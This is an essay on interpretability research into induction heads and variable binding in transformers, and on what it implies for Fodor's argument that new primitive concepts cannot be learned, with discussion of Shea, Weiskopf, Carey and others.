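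The result changed with Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Induction heads then mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as the models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports the same split in its own models. It also reports that models that gained layers during training, or ran the same layers repeatedly, relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did.

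Much of the dispute therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Induction heads help a model make use of a long text, while learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on other heads. In the smallest models, however, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head changed the difference in loss no more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues found their clearest effects in small models. These results may not conflict, because Olsson and colleagues' cleanest cases had no feed-forward networks, and Yin and Steinhardt deliberately spared some heads that did both jobs.

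The labels may also obscure an agreement about mechanism. Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82. If they are right, few-shot learning does depend on a kind of induction, performed over roles by heads that the prefix-matching score misses. But their evidence comes from two rules in one model, and Yin and Steinhardt's tasks were far more varied. Feucht and colleagues found only weak correlations between function-vector heads and their concept heads. In their translation experiments, inserting the output of function-vector heads changed the answer's language but not its meaning, while inserting the output of concept heads changed its meaning but not its language.

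Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost their induction scores as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. Feucht and colleagues saw something similar for some concept heads in one model, and less clearly in another. The head persists through this change as a set of weights in the same place in the network, but the information it carries afterward, such as "the task is to give opposites", may not have been anywhere in the network when the head was copying tokens. These histories therefore don't show that networks only put old capacities to new use.

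### A slot that works like a variable

Millière and Buckner make the strongest claim about what the basic circuit represents. They compare the part of the residual stream that holds the previous token to a variable in a program. They consider the circuit an example of what the philosopher Nicholas Shea calls non-content-specific computation, in which one procedure applies to any content.

Millière and Buckner point out that one head in the circuit stores the token and a head in a later layer retrieves it, much as a program stores a value in a variable and uses it later. They compare this to indirect addressing, in which a computer finds a value by first looking up where it is. The comparison bears on an older argument about whether neural networks can think in a structured way. Critics of connectionism such as Fodor held that networks without built-in symbols could not apply a rule systematically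 to new cases. Success on characters that never appeared in training is the sort of behaviour they thought such networks would lack.

Millière later tested the idea on a network that had to learn to use variables explicitly. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 lines such as "b = 8" or "q = b", followed by a last line naming the variable whose value the network had to give. If a program contained b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line named z, the answer was 8. Finding the answer took one to four steps, and every program contained chains of assignments irrelevant to the answer.

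| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | That the answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | To give the digit from the first line, or sometimes the second |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | To follow the chain of assignments |

The shortcut in the middle stage worked surprisingly often because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. The network got over 90% of the programs right when the answer was on the first line. It never dropped this shortcut. Throughout training, when Wu and colleagues altered the activity that carries the first line's digit straight to the end, the answer changed in more than 80% of the relevant programs. The general method developed on top of the shortcut and overrode it where it failed.

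To see how the network stored the assignments, the researchers looked for the parts of the residual stream that best predicted the digit on a line and the letter on its left. They found 10 directions for digits and 26 for letters, then exchanged only those parts between two programs. Like the exchange at B and C in the toy example, this gives the network a false value for a letter and tests whether its answer follows that value. The answer changed as predicted in 92% of the digit exchanges and 87% of the letter exchanges.

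In the programs, a letter can receive any digit or the value of another letter, and the network has to follow several links. The slot in an induction circuit can hold only the preceding token, and the circuit looks in it once. The lookup also runs in the opposite direction. A program uses a variable's name to find its value, while the induction head uses the value A to find the position whose slot contains it. It may be closer to treat A as the name and B as its value in this text, so that "Doctor" stands for "Gigamuru" until something else follows "Doctor".

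### Behaving like a variable and having one

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the network has variables. Millière and Buckner themselves write only that the slot is "rather like" a variable and that the circuit is "somewhat analogous" to indirect addressing. One reason for doubt is that the slot is inexact. A variable in a program holds any value of the right type equally well, but Bietti and colleagues' narrow induction head worked for only a few characters, and the roles in Yang and colleagues' model carry traces of the tokens that fill them.

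Yang and colleagues reply that people are inexact too. How well people reason about a rule depends on the subject matter, as psychologists have known since the 1960s, and the brain may also process symbols only approximately. If a trace of content disqualifies the network as a symbol processor, it may disqualify people too. A follower of Fodor would probably answer that people grasp the rule perfectly but make mistakes in applying it because their memory and attention are limited. It is hard to see how that distinction applies to a circuit whose encoding is itself inexact.

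Another doubt is that "variable" is only our description, and that almost any system could be made to fit it with enough ingenuity. Exchange experiments provide the best evidence against this. If the network uses a variable, putting a new value in the slot should change its answer just as changing the variable would change the program's answer. A loose redescription either makes no such predictions or makes ones that fail. Wu and colleagues' success rates are high enough to take the description seriously, but the experiments failed in 8 to 13% of cases, so it is still an approximation.

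Classicists, who think the mind manipulates symbols according to rules, respond differently. According to Wu and colleagues, classicists allow that a network might behave systematically, but say it would then merely be implementing a classical architecture. This response doesn't deny that the network has variables, but treats them as part of that architecture.

Paul Smolensky, who called Fodor's argument a tautology in 2005, has since shown that such an implementation is possible. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), he, Fernandez and colleagues designed a small programming language for manipulating symbols and a way to translate its programs exactly into the weights of a slightly modified transformer. One example task is to turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)" after seeing a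 single example, and the same method has to work on strings of nonsense. Because they built the network by hand, it isn't evidence that trained models work this way. But they argue that if trained models do use these mechanisms, that would vindicate symbolic theory and show that symbol processing can arise through learning from data, which nobody has achieved with purely symbolic systems.

If the trained network implements variables and the untrained one had no working variable, then the variables arrived during training. This is uncomfortable for a classicist who also accepts Fodor's view of learning. Such a classicist can reply that the architecture contained the variables all along. Yang and colleagues offer some support for this reply, noting that every transformer starts with a way to measure the similarity of two vectors, and with queries and keys that are separate from the values they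 retrieve, which is already a form of indirection. But every attention head has these features, including the many that never do anything like induction. Training added a particular slot and a head that reads it.

Part of the sceptic's case also depends on a standard that ordinary variables would fail. A cell in a computer's memory is a variable only because a program writes to it and reads from it in the right way, so a network state that is used in that way well enough is a variable too. Concepts may be different. Fodor denied that playing the right role is enough to make a state a concept, and he could say that a slot filled with the code for "Doctor" lets the network predict the next word without giving it any thought about what came before. Exchanging activity tests only what a state does in the network, so even a perfect success rate would not have changed his mind.

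## How philosophers explain the arrival of new representations

Whether the slot in an induction circuit counts as a new representation depends partly on what gives a state its content, meaning what makes it about one thing and not another. Laurence and Margolis argue that Fodor's own theory of content shows how people could learn the primitive concepts he said nobody can learn.

### Linking a new symbol to the world

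According to the theory Fodor set out in 1990, the concept DOG is about dogs because dogs cause people to think DOG. Other things can cause the same thought by mistake, such as a large cat running across a dark road. Fodor dealt with mistakes by asking which causal link depends on the other. Cats would not make people think DOG unless dogs did, but dogs would do so even if cats never had. He called this asymmetric dependence.

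On this theory, having the concept of a dog doesn't require any particular beliefs about dogs. A vet and a toddler can share the concept as long as each has a mental symbol with the right link to dogs. Something has to maintain that link, and Laurence and Margolis call it a sustaining mechanism. It usually consists of stored information and habits of inference, which connect the symbol to dogs without being parts of the concept. Similarly, a doorbell's wiring explains why the bell rings when someone is at the door, but the wiring isn't part of what the ring means.

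This lets them spell out the case that Laurence put to Fodor in 2005. A child meets an unfamiliar animal, creates a new mental symbol for it, and stores its shape, movements and sounds. She also assumes that animals of this kind share a hidden nature. The stored appearance brings the symbol to mind when she meets another such animal, and the assumption makes her withdraw the symbol if the animal turns out to be a toy. Together, the appearance and the assumption produce the dependence that Fodor's theory requires.

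Young children appear to have both habits. Barbara Landau and her colleagues taught three-year-olds a made-up name for an object. The children accepted the name for objects of the same shape 95% of the time and for objects of a different shape 60%. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog that had lost either its blood and bones or its fur. The children were more likely to say that losing the insides changed what the animal was or could do.

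The child's new symbol is not a combination of older ones, so it is primitive, and she acquired it by collecting information about the animals it refers to. Laurence and Margolis think this is a better reply to Fodor than listing kinds of learning that involve no hypotheses, such as coming to loathe a food after one bad meal. Fodor can restate his argument without mentioning hypotheses. He could say that every concept is either constructed from primitives or innate, and that ordinary concepts are not constructed. The sustaining mechanism adds another possibility, in which older concepts help connect a new symbol to the world but do not become parts of it.

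In 1998 Fodor suggested that people might acquire concepts through a purely neurological process, with no psychological explanation. He then had to explain why people get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from teapots. He answered that being a doorknob depends partly on us, because a doorknob is whatever human minds settle on after meeting typical examples. Laurence and Margolis call this answer ingenious but unnecessary. They argue that people get the concept DOG from dogs because dogs supply the information that the sustaining mechanism, which links the concept to dogs, uses.

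According to Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Fodor had accepted by 2008 that some concepts arise through processes that involve no hypothesis testing. But he still counted these concepts as innate, because innate constraints determine how the processes work. That standard seems too broad. Every learner starts with some mechanism it did not learn, so everything it learned would count as innate.

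In an induction circuit, the previous-token head could be the sustaining mechanism. Its weights maintain the link between a state of the residual stream and the fact that A came just before, and another head could maintain the same link. But a child starts with much that a transformer with random weights lacks, including an interest in shape, a belief that things have hidden natures and the ability to create a new symbol when she needs one. Laurence and Margolis acknowledge that their model requires considerable innate structure.

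### Coining

Weiskopf (2008), in *The origins of concepts*, objects to Fodor's idea of learning. If learning is only the confirmation of hypotheses, then nobody can learn a concept, but he thinks that this definition has "an air of stipulation about it". A person can learn to answer "XOL" on seeing "WEV", or learn to spot a complicated shape at a glance, without confirming any proposition. He counts a change as learning if it meets four conditions:

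- It comes about through a psychological process.
- The environment drives it, and it is suitably sensitive to the environment.
- It lasts.
- It improves how the creature performs some mental task, or lets it perform a new one.

For concepts, he proposes a process called coining. The thinker judges that there is some category worth thinking about, then introduces a new symbol for it. Suppose a girl sees her father shave every morning. She can already think of "the kind of thing Daddy uses on his face every morning", and she coins RAZOR for things of that kind. The description only helps her fix what the symbol is about. If her father switched to wax, the description would pick out wax, but RAZOR would still be about razors.

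A nativist can object that the girl has only repackaged an old content, because she could already pick out razors with the description. Weiskopf answers that being a razor and being what Daddy uses are different properties, even if they apply to the same objects. Someone who could point to every cat could pick out all the cats by thinking "that one, or that one, or that one", but she would not thereby have the concept CAT. He therefore measures expressive power by the properties that a system can represent directly, and on that measure coining increases it. A nativist who measures it by what the system can pick out in any way will find no increase. The cat example gives some reason to prefer Weiskopf's measure, but the disagreement is partly about what "express" means.

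Another objection starts from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that beliefs and reasoning run on a fixed mental architecture, which they cannot change. If the mind's primitive symbols are part of that architecture, no rational process could add new ones. Weiskopf replies that only the rules for combining symbols need to be fixed. A mind could gain a symbol without changing those rules, just as a language can gain a noun without changing its grammar.

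Training a transformer resembles coining a term for a category in one respect, because it changes what different parts of the residual stream encode while leaving the number of layers and the attention equation unchanged. But an induction head also adds something closer to a rule, which applies to whatever tokens the text contains. Training can therefore do more than coining, and without the reasoning that coining requires, since no part of the network first judges that there is a category worth naming.

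### How correlation becomes representation

Laurence, Margolis and Weiskopf all explain new concepts by appeal to concepts the thinker already has. Shea thinks a new representation can arise from material that represents nothing. According to him, Fodor's argument tacitly assumes that a psychological account of how a representation arises must present it as a rational step from the contents of earlier ones. Shea calls this kind of account explanation by content. If it were the only kind of psychological explanation, any representation a thinker could not reach by such steps would have to be innate or the result of something like a bump on the head.

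Fodor made the same assumption when he attacked connectionism. Connectionists hold that a network's representations are distributed over many units, the simple elements whose activity the network computes. Fodor asked what the representations are distributed over and offered two answers. If they are distributed over neurons, connectionists are only describing how brains implement a mind, which leaves psychology unchanged. If they are distributed over smaller representations, such as units that each stand for a minor feature, connectionism repeats the old view that concepts consist of simpler concepts, a view Fodor thought had failed.

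Shea answers that the units need be neither. He describes a network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell built to classify colours. In one version, the input for each colour patch was 12 readings of reflected light, each scaled to a number from 0 to 255 and written as eight binary digits, so the network had 96 input units. A reading of 211 enters the network as 11010011, and it is hard to regard a single 1 in that string as representing anything by itself. The units still matter to psychology, because their activity explains what the network learns.

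Before training, a unit can carry what Shea calls correlational information. One thing carries this information about another if its presence changes the probability of the other, as dark clouds make rain more likely. Such information is everywhere, and Shea notes that philosophers on all sides agree it is not enough for representation.

His main example is NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987. They trained it to turn English spelling into codes for speech sounds, starting from arbitrary weights. At first, activity in its hidden layer correlated with many features of the text but formed no relevant groups. Training corrected only the output, but by the end the patterns in the hidden layer fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, which later processing used to choose the right sound.

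Shea applies two theories of content to decide whether the two groups represent vowels and consonants. Fodor's theory requires a one-way dependence, and the hidden pattern for vowels meets this requirement. The pattern may also correlate with certain letter shapes, but the network would not have come to respond to the shapes if it had not come to respond to vowels. On Shea's own theory, infotel semantics, a state's content is whichever of its many correlations explains why training made the system behave as it does. Vowels fit here too, because telling them from consonants helps the network produce the right sounds. On both theories, the hidden layer contains a representation after training but not before.

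NETtalk had input representations from the start, since its designers fed it coded text, but these contributed to its learning only as causes. Nobody defined a vowel for the network as a complicated property of letter strings, and the network did not infer that vowels exist. According to Shea, learning of this kind is a psychological process that creates content without drawing on earlier content.

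Fodorians have several answers. Raijmakers (2004) reports the objection that whatever a network's hidden units learn must still be composed of earlier elements, as with Fodor's human learner. Shea would reply that this assumes what he rejects. A second answer starts from Shea's admission that there is no agreed theory of content and that the "would not have" claims in Fodor's theory are hard to check. The verdict on NETtalk does depend on a theory of content, though it helps that two quite different theories give the same verdict.

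A third possible answer is that a concept is part of a complete thought, and NETtalk, a program that pronounces words, has no thoughts. Shea acknowledges that he moves between concepts and simpler representations, because Fodor's reasoning applies equally to both. If Fodor restricted the argument to concepts in his strict sense, NETtalk would no longer be a counterexample, but the argument would leave open whether a network can gain simpler representations.

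### The previous-token code on Shea's account

The discussion below extends Shea's account to transformers, which he did not write about. No philosopher seems to have argued directly from induction heads to a conclusion about nativism.

Even with random weights, a transformer's activity carries a lot of correlational information about the previous token. In ordinary English, the code for "York" at some position makes it more likely that "New" came before it, even without attention. Attention adds more information. Suppose that a head attends evenly to every position, and that ten different tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, precede the current one. If the head's average contains the code for token A, the chance that A came immediately before rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10.

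That is a 5,000-fold increase, but the same average is equally strong evidence that A came two places back, or ten. Random weights also leave a faint trace of the order, and later layers would respond to it haphazardly. But on infotel semantics, a state's content is the correlation that explains why training shaped the system as it did. Training has not yet shaped this system, so the account gives this activity no content.

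The next stage is clearest in the simplified transformer, where the second layer begins to match tokens while the first still passes on an even blend. The second layer now uses the state it receives from the first. At this stage, the state's useful correlation is roughly with A having occurred somewhere earlier, so that is the content it should have. As the first layer's attention sharpens, the fact that A came immediately before becomes the better explanation of why the circuit predicts well.

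| Stage | What the activity at B mainly carries | What uses it | Content on infotel semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | A occurred earlier | Nothing that training has shaped | None |
| Second layer starts to match | A occurred earlier | The forming induction head | Roughly "A came earlier" |
| Finished circuit | A came immediately before | The induction head | "Preceded by A" |

This seems to satisfy Shea's account of how a new representation can arise, because the finished code has a content that the network did not reach by reasoning from other contents. The middle row also allows for a gradual arrival, since the content can start out vague and become more specific.

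The case is less clear-cut than NETtalk in one important way. The content "preceded by A" includes A, and the network had a code for A from the start, just as NETtalk had codes for letters. A Fodorian can therefore reply again that the new code is only a complex representation built from parts the network already had. Part of the answer is that each network apparently learns its own previous-token code, as the clamping experiments suggested. A later layer therefore has to learn to read that code and cannot treat it as the familiar symbol for A in a new place.

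That answer shows that the network had to build the code, but not that the code is primitive. If "preceded by" is a separate part of the code's content, nothing with that part seems to have existed before training. If it only describes where the head writes, there may be no new primitive. The induction circuit is therefore a good example of a representation arising in a way that Fodor's argument left out, but a weaker example of a new primitive. It would be a stronger example of a new primitive if the code, like NETtalk's division into vowels and consonants, had no visible relation to any input.

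The order in which the heads form has only a limited effect on this verdict. On Shea's account, the code becomes a representation as soon as training shapes any component to use it for the information it carries. If previous-token attention comes first, as it does in the Pythia models, the induction head is a later user of the code. The phase change would then put an existing representation to new use, but the network would still have gained that representation during training.

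If the code and its reader develop together, a proposal by the philosopher Ned Block fits better. Laurence and Margolis discuss it as an alternative to their own. Block held that a concept gets at least part of its content from its role in inference, so people can acquire a group of interrelated concepts all at once. His example was his first physics course, where he learned "energy", "momentum" and "mass" by learning to use them together, without first defining them in terms he already knew. This view would explain why neither half of an induction circuit means much without the other. The difficulty is saying which inferential relations matter to a concept's content. If they all do, any change in a person's beliefs changes every concept she has, and two people would almost never share one.

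### Selection or brute cause

A nativist can pose a dilemma to anyone who offers a neural network as a counterexample. Either gradient descent selects from options that were already available, so the network gains nothing new, or it is a brute cause that rearranges the weights, so the network learns nothing.

Carey gives a good reason to reject the claim that training selects among possible representations. She argues that learning has to start from representations the learner can already use. If learning is hypothesis testing, it can only choose among those, and she considers it misleading to treat everything a learner might one day think as a space of hypotheses. At the start of training, anything a transformer can use has to come from its current weights.

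Looking at how brute causes behave helps to decide whether gradient descent is one. One mark of triggering is an arbitrary link between the trigger and what it releases. Weiskopf adds another, that only the trigger's occurrence matters, however good or bad the evidence it provides. The first three rows below are real cases he compares. The third assumes the theory that children are born with a few grammatical switches to set.

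| Case | What brings it about | What the experience contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Young canaries switch to the adult song | A hormone injection | Nothing: they had not heard the song before |
| A chick imprints on its mother | Seeing a suitable object | Which object it treats as its mother |
| A child settles a rule of word order | Hearing the language | Which of a few built-in options applies |
| A transformer forms induction heads | Text in which repeats are a good guide | Whether the heads form, and for which tokens |

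The canaries had learned to imitate irregular artificial songs fairly well, but dropped them soon after the injection. Their adult song is a close animal parallel to a concept acquired by taking a vitamin pill rather than by learning. The induction circuit is different, since exposure to repeated tokens alone did not produce it when Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text.

Learning induction differs from setting a grammatical switch, because a switch selects a complete grammar that the child's mind already encodes, and a randomly initialized transformer does not encode induction. A nativist might still make the comparison, and say that the architecture offers a few built-in circuits and the training text determines which one is used. But in Singh and colleagues' network, although any second-layer head could take on the induction role, each had to acquire it over many updates.

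Because gradient descent depends on data, the charge that it is a brute cause is much weaker. Fodor could still insist that a weight update responds to usefulness, not evidence. Carey's definition of learning includes weight updates, because it requires only that a scientist can see the input as evidence for the change, not that the learner weigh that evidence. For example, rats that fall ill after eating a new food later avoid it, through a specialised mechanism that doesn't involve comparing alternatives. On Fodor's narrower definition, neither this nor gradient descent is learning.

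A harder objection is that natural selection also fits organisms to their surroundings, but without learning. Birds, for example, do not learn to have wings. Training a network may be more like evolution than learning. Shea offers a useful test for telling the two apart, which is to ask where the information came from. Within half an hour of birth, babies prefer to look at moving patterns that resemble a face, so this match between baby and world must come from evolution. A baby who later recognises a particular man, John, must have got the information from seeing him.

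By this test, the attention equation corresponds to what evolution provides, since engineers chose it before training. The information that repeated sequences help predict the next token came from the training text. Training also changes a single network step by step in response to its own errors, while evolution acts on a population without changing any individual's genes. Both points make training more like individual learning than like evolution.

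Fodor's argument about doorknobs also fails for the example of John. One can argue that being a doorknob depends on how human minds respond, but, as Shea points out, being John does not. Whether B followed A earlier in a text doesn't depend on human responses either. If gradient descent were a brute cause, insensitive to evidence, it would be a strange coincidence that training on text full of reliable repeats produces a circuit for exploiting repeats.

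The remaining part of the objection is that the network may not be doing the learning, since a separate program computes and applies the updates. Weiskopf discusses an imaginary pill that rewires a person's brain into that of a Latin speaker. He denies that the person learned Latin, because memory, attention and perception had no part in the change. Gradient descent differs from the pill because it calculates each update from the network's own activity and errors on a piece of text. For Shea, that makes it a form of statistical learning and so part of psychology.

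Weiskopf's conditions give a less certain result. He excludes the immune system, which adapts to its environment very well, because it isn't part of a cognitive system. Someone who doubts that a language model has any cognition could exclude training on the same grounds. But this would be an objection to calling the network a learner of any kind, and it would apply equally if the network had started with every concept Fodor listed.

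### Carey, Rey and whether speed matters

The phase change attracted attention because it is abrupt. In her debate with Rey, Carey takes "discontinuities" in children's thinking as evidence of new representational resources, but this does not make abruptness a sign of something new. She calls a change discontinuous when the later system of concepts is more powerful than the one it grew from, or when the earlier system cannot express the later one's contents. Some of her examples take years of study, and many people never complete them.

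Carey's best-known example is how children learn whole numbers. Children first learn to recite "one, two, three" as a list with little meaning. Later they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one more object, and the words come to stand for exact numbers. Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. She argues that the resulting concepts are new primitives, because children could not have defined them with the concepts they had before.

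Rey disputed this in *Innate and Learned* (2014), and Carey replied the same year. By her account, Rey calls a concept "manifest" if a person can use it now and "possessed" if it could become manifest. He allows that manifest concepts may change discontinuously and that bootstrapping may help cause this. But he holds that expressive power depends on possessed concepts, so evidence about what a child can think at each age is irrelevant to it. Carey objects that this sense of possession is empty and that only manifest concepts can be used in learning. She argues that if DOG cannot be defined in terms of earlier concepts, gaining it adds to what the child's system can express.

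Rey also accused Carey of ignoring the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Every emerald examined so far fits both the rule "emeralds are green" and the rule "emeralds are green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards". A learner cannot choose between these rules from the evidence alone, and so must already favour one. Carey replied that her account of bootstrapping does not have to justify induction.

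A similar puzzle arises for transformers. Elhage and colleagues' induction heads worked even on repeated random strings, though the training text was equally consistent with a rule that copies in ordinary prose and does something else with random strings. Something in the architecture or training procedure must have favoured the simpler rule. A nativist can fairly call that preference innate, but a preference for simple rules is much less than an innate concept of "the token that followed the last A".

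Gopnik (2011), another critic of Fodor, sees no need for a radical discontinuity between the concepts children start with and those they learn. *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change* argues that the same probabilistic principles can explain both. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new primitives, but think processes besides bootstrapping can produce them.

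Speed is a poor guide to which kind of change has taken place. The dax learner became certain of SMALL OR RED after a single example, although she could express that hypothesis from the start. Triggering would also be sudden, as the canaries' change of song was. A child can coin a concept on first meeting something new, and Weiskopf considers this a real gain. Chicks imprint rapidly, but Weiskopf counts part of the process as learning, because they search for a good match to their built-in template and can reverse their choice for a time.

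If a jump is about equally likely whether or not a network has gained a representation, seeing one should not change anyone's mind. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the network has gained a representation, and that a jump is 80% likely either way, should still think the chance is 50% after seeing a jump.

Lavie and colleagues' comparison of softmax and linear attention gives a more direct reason not to rely on speed. Both kinds of head came to carry the same information about which token came before, the softmax head suddenly and the linear head gradually. If suddenness were the mark of a new representation, only the softmax head would have gained one, even though the two heads do not differ in any relevant way except in how they turn scores into weights.
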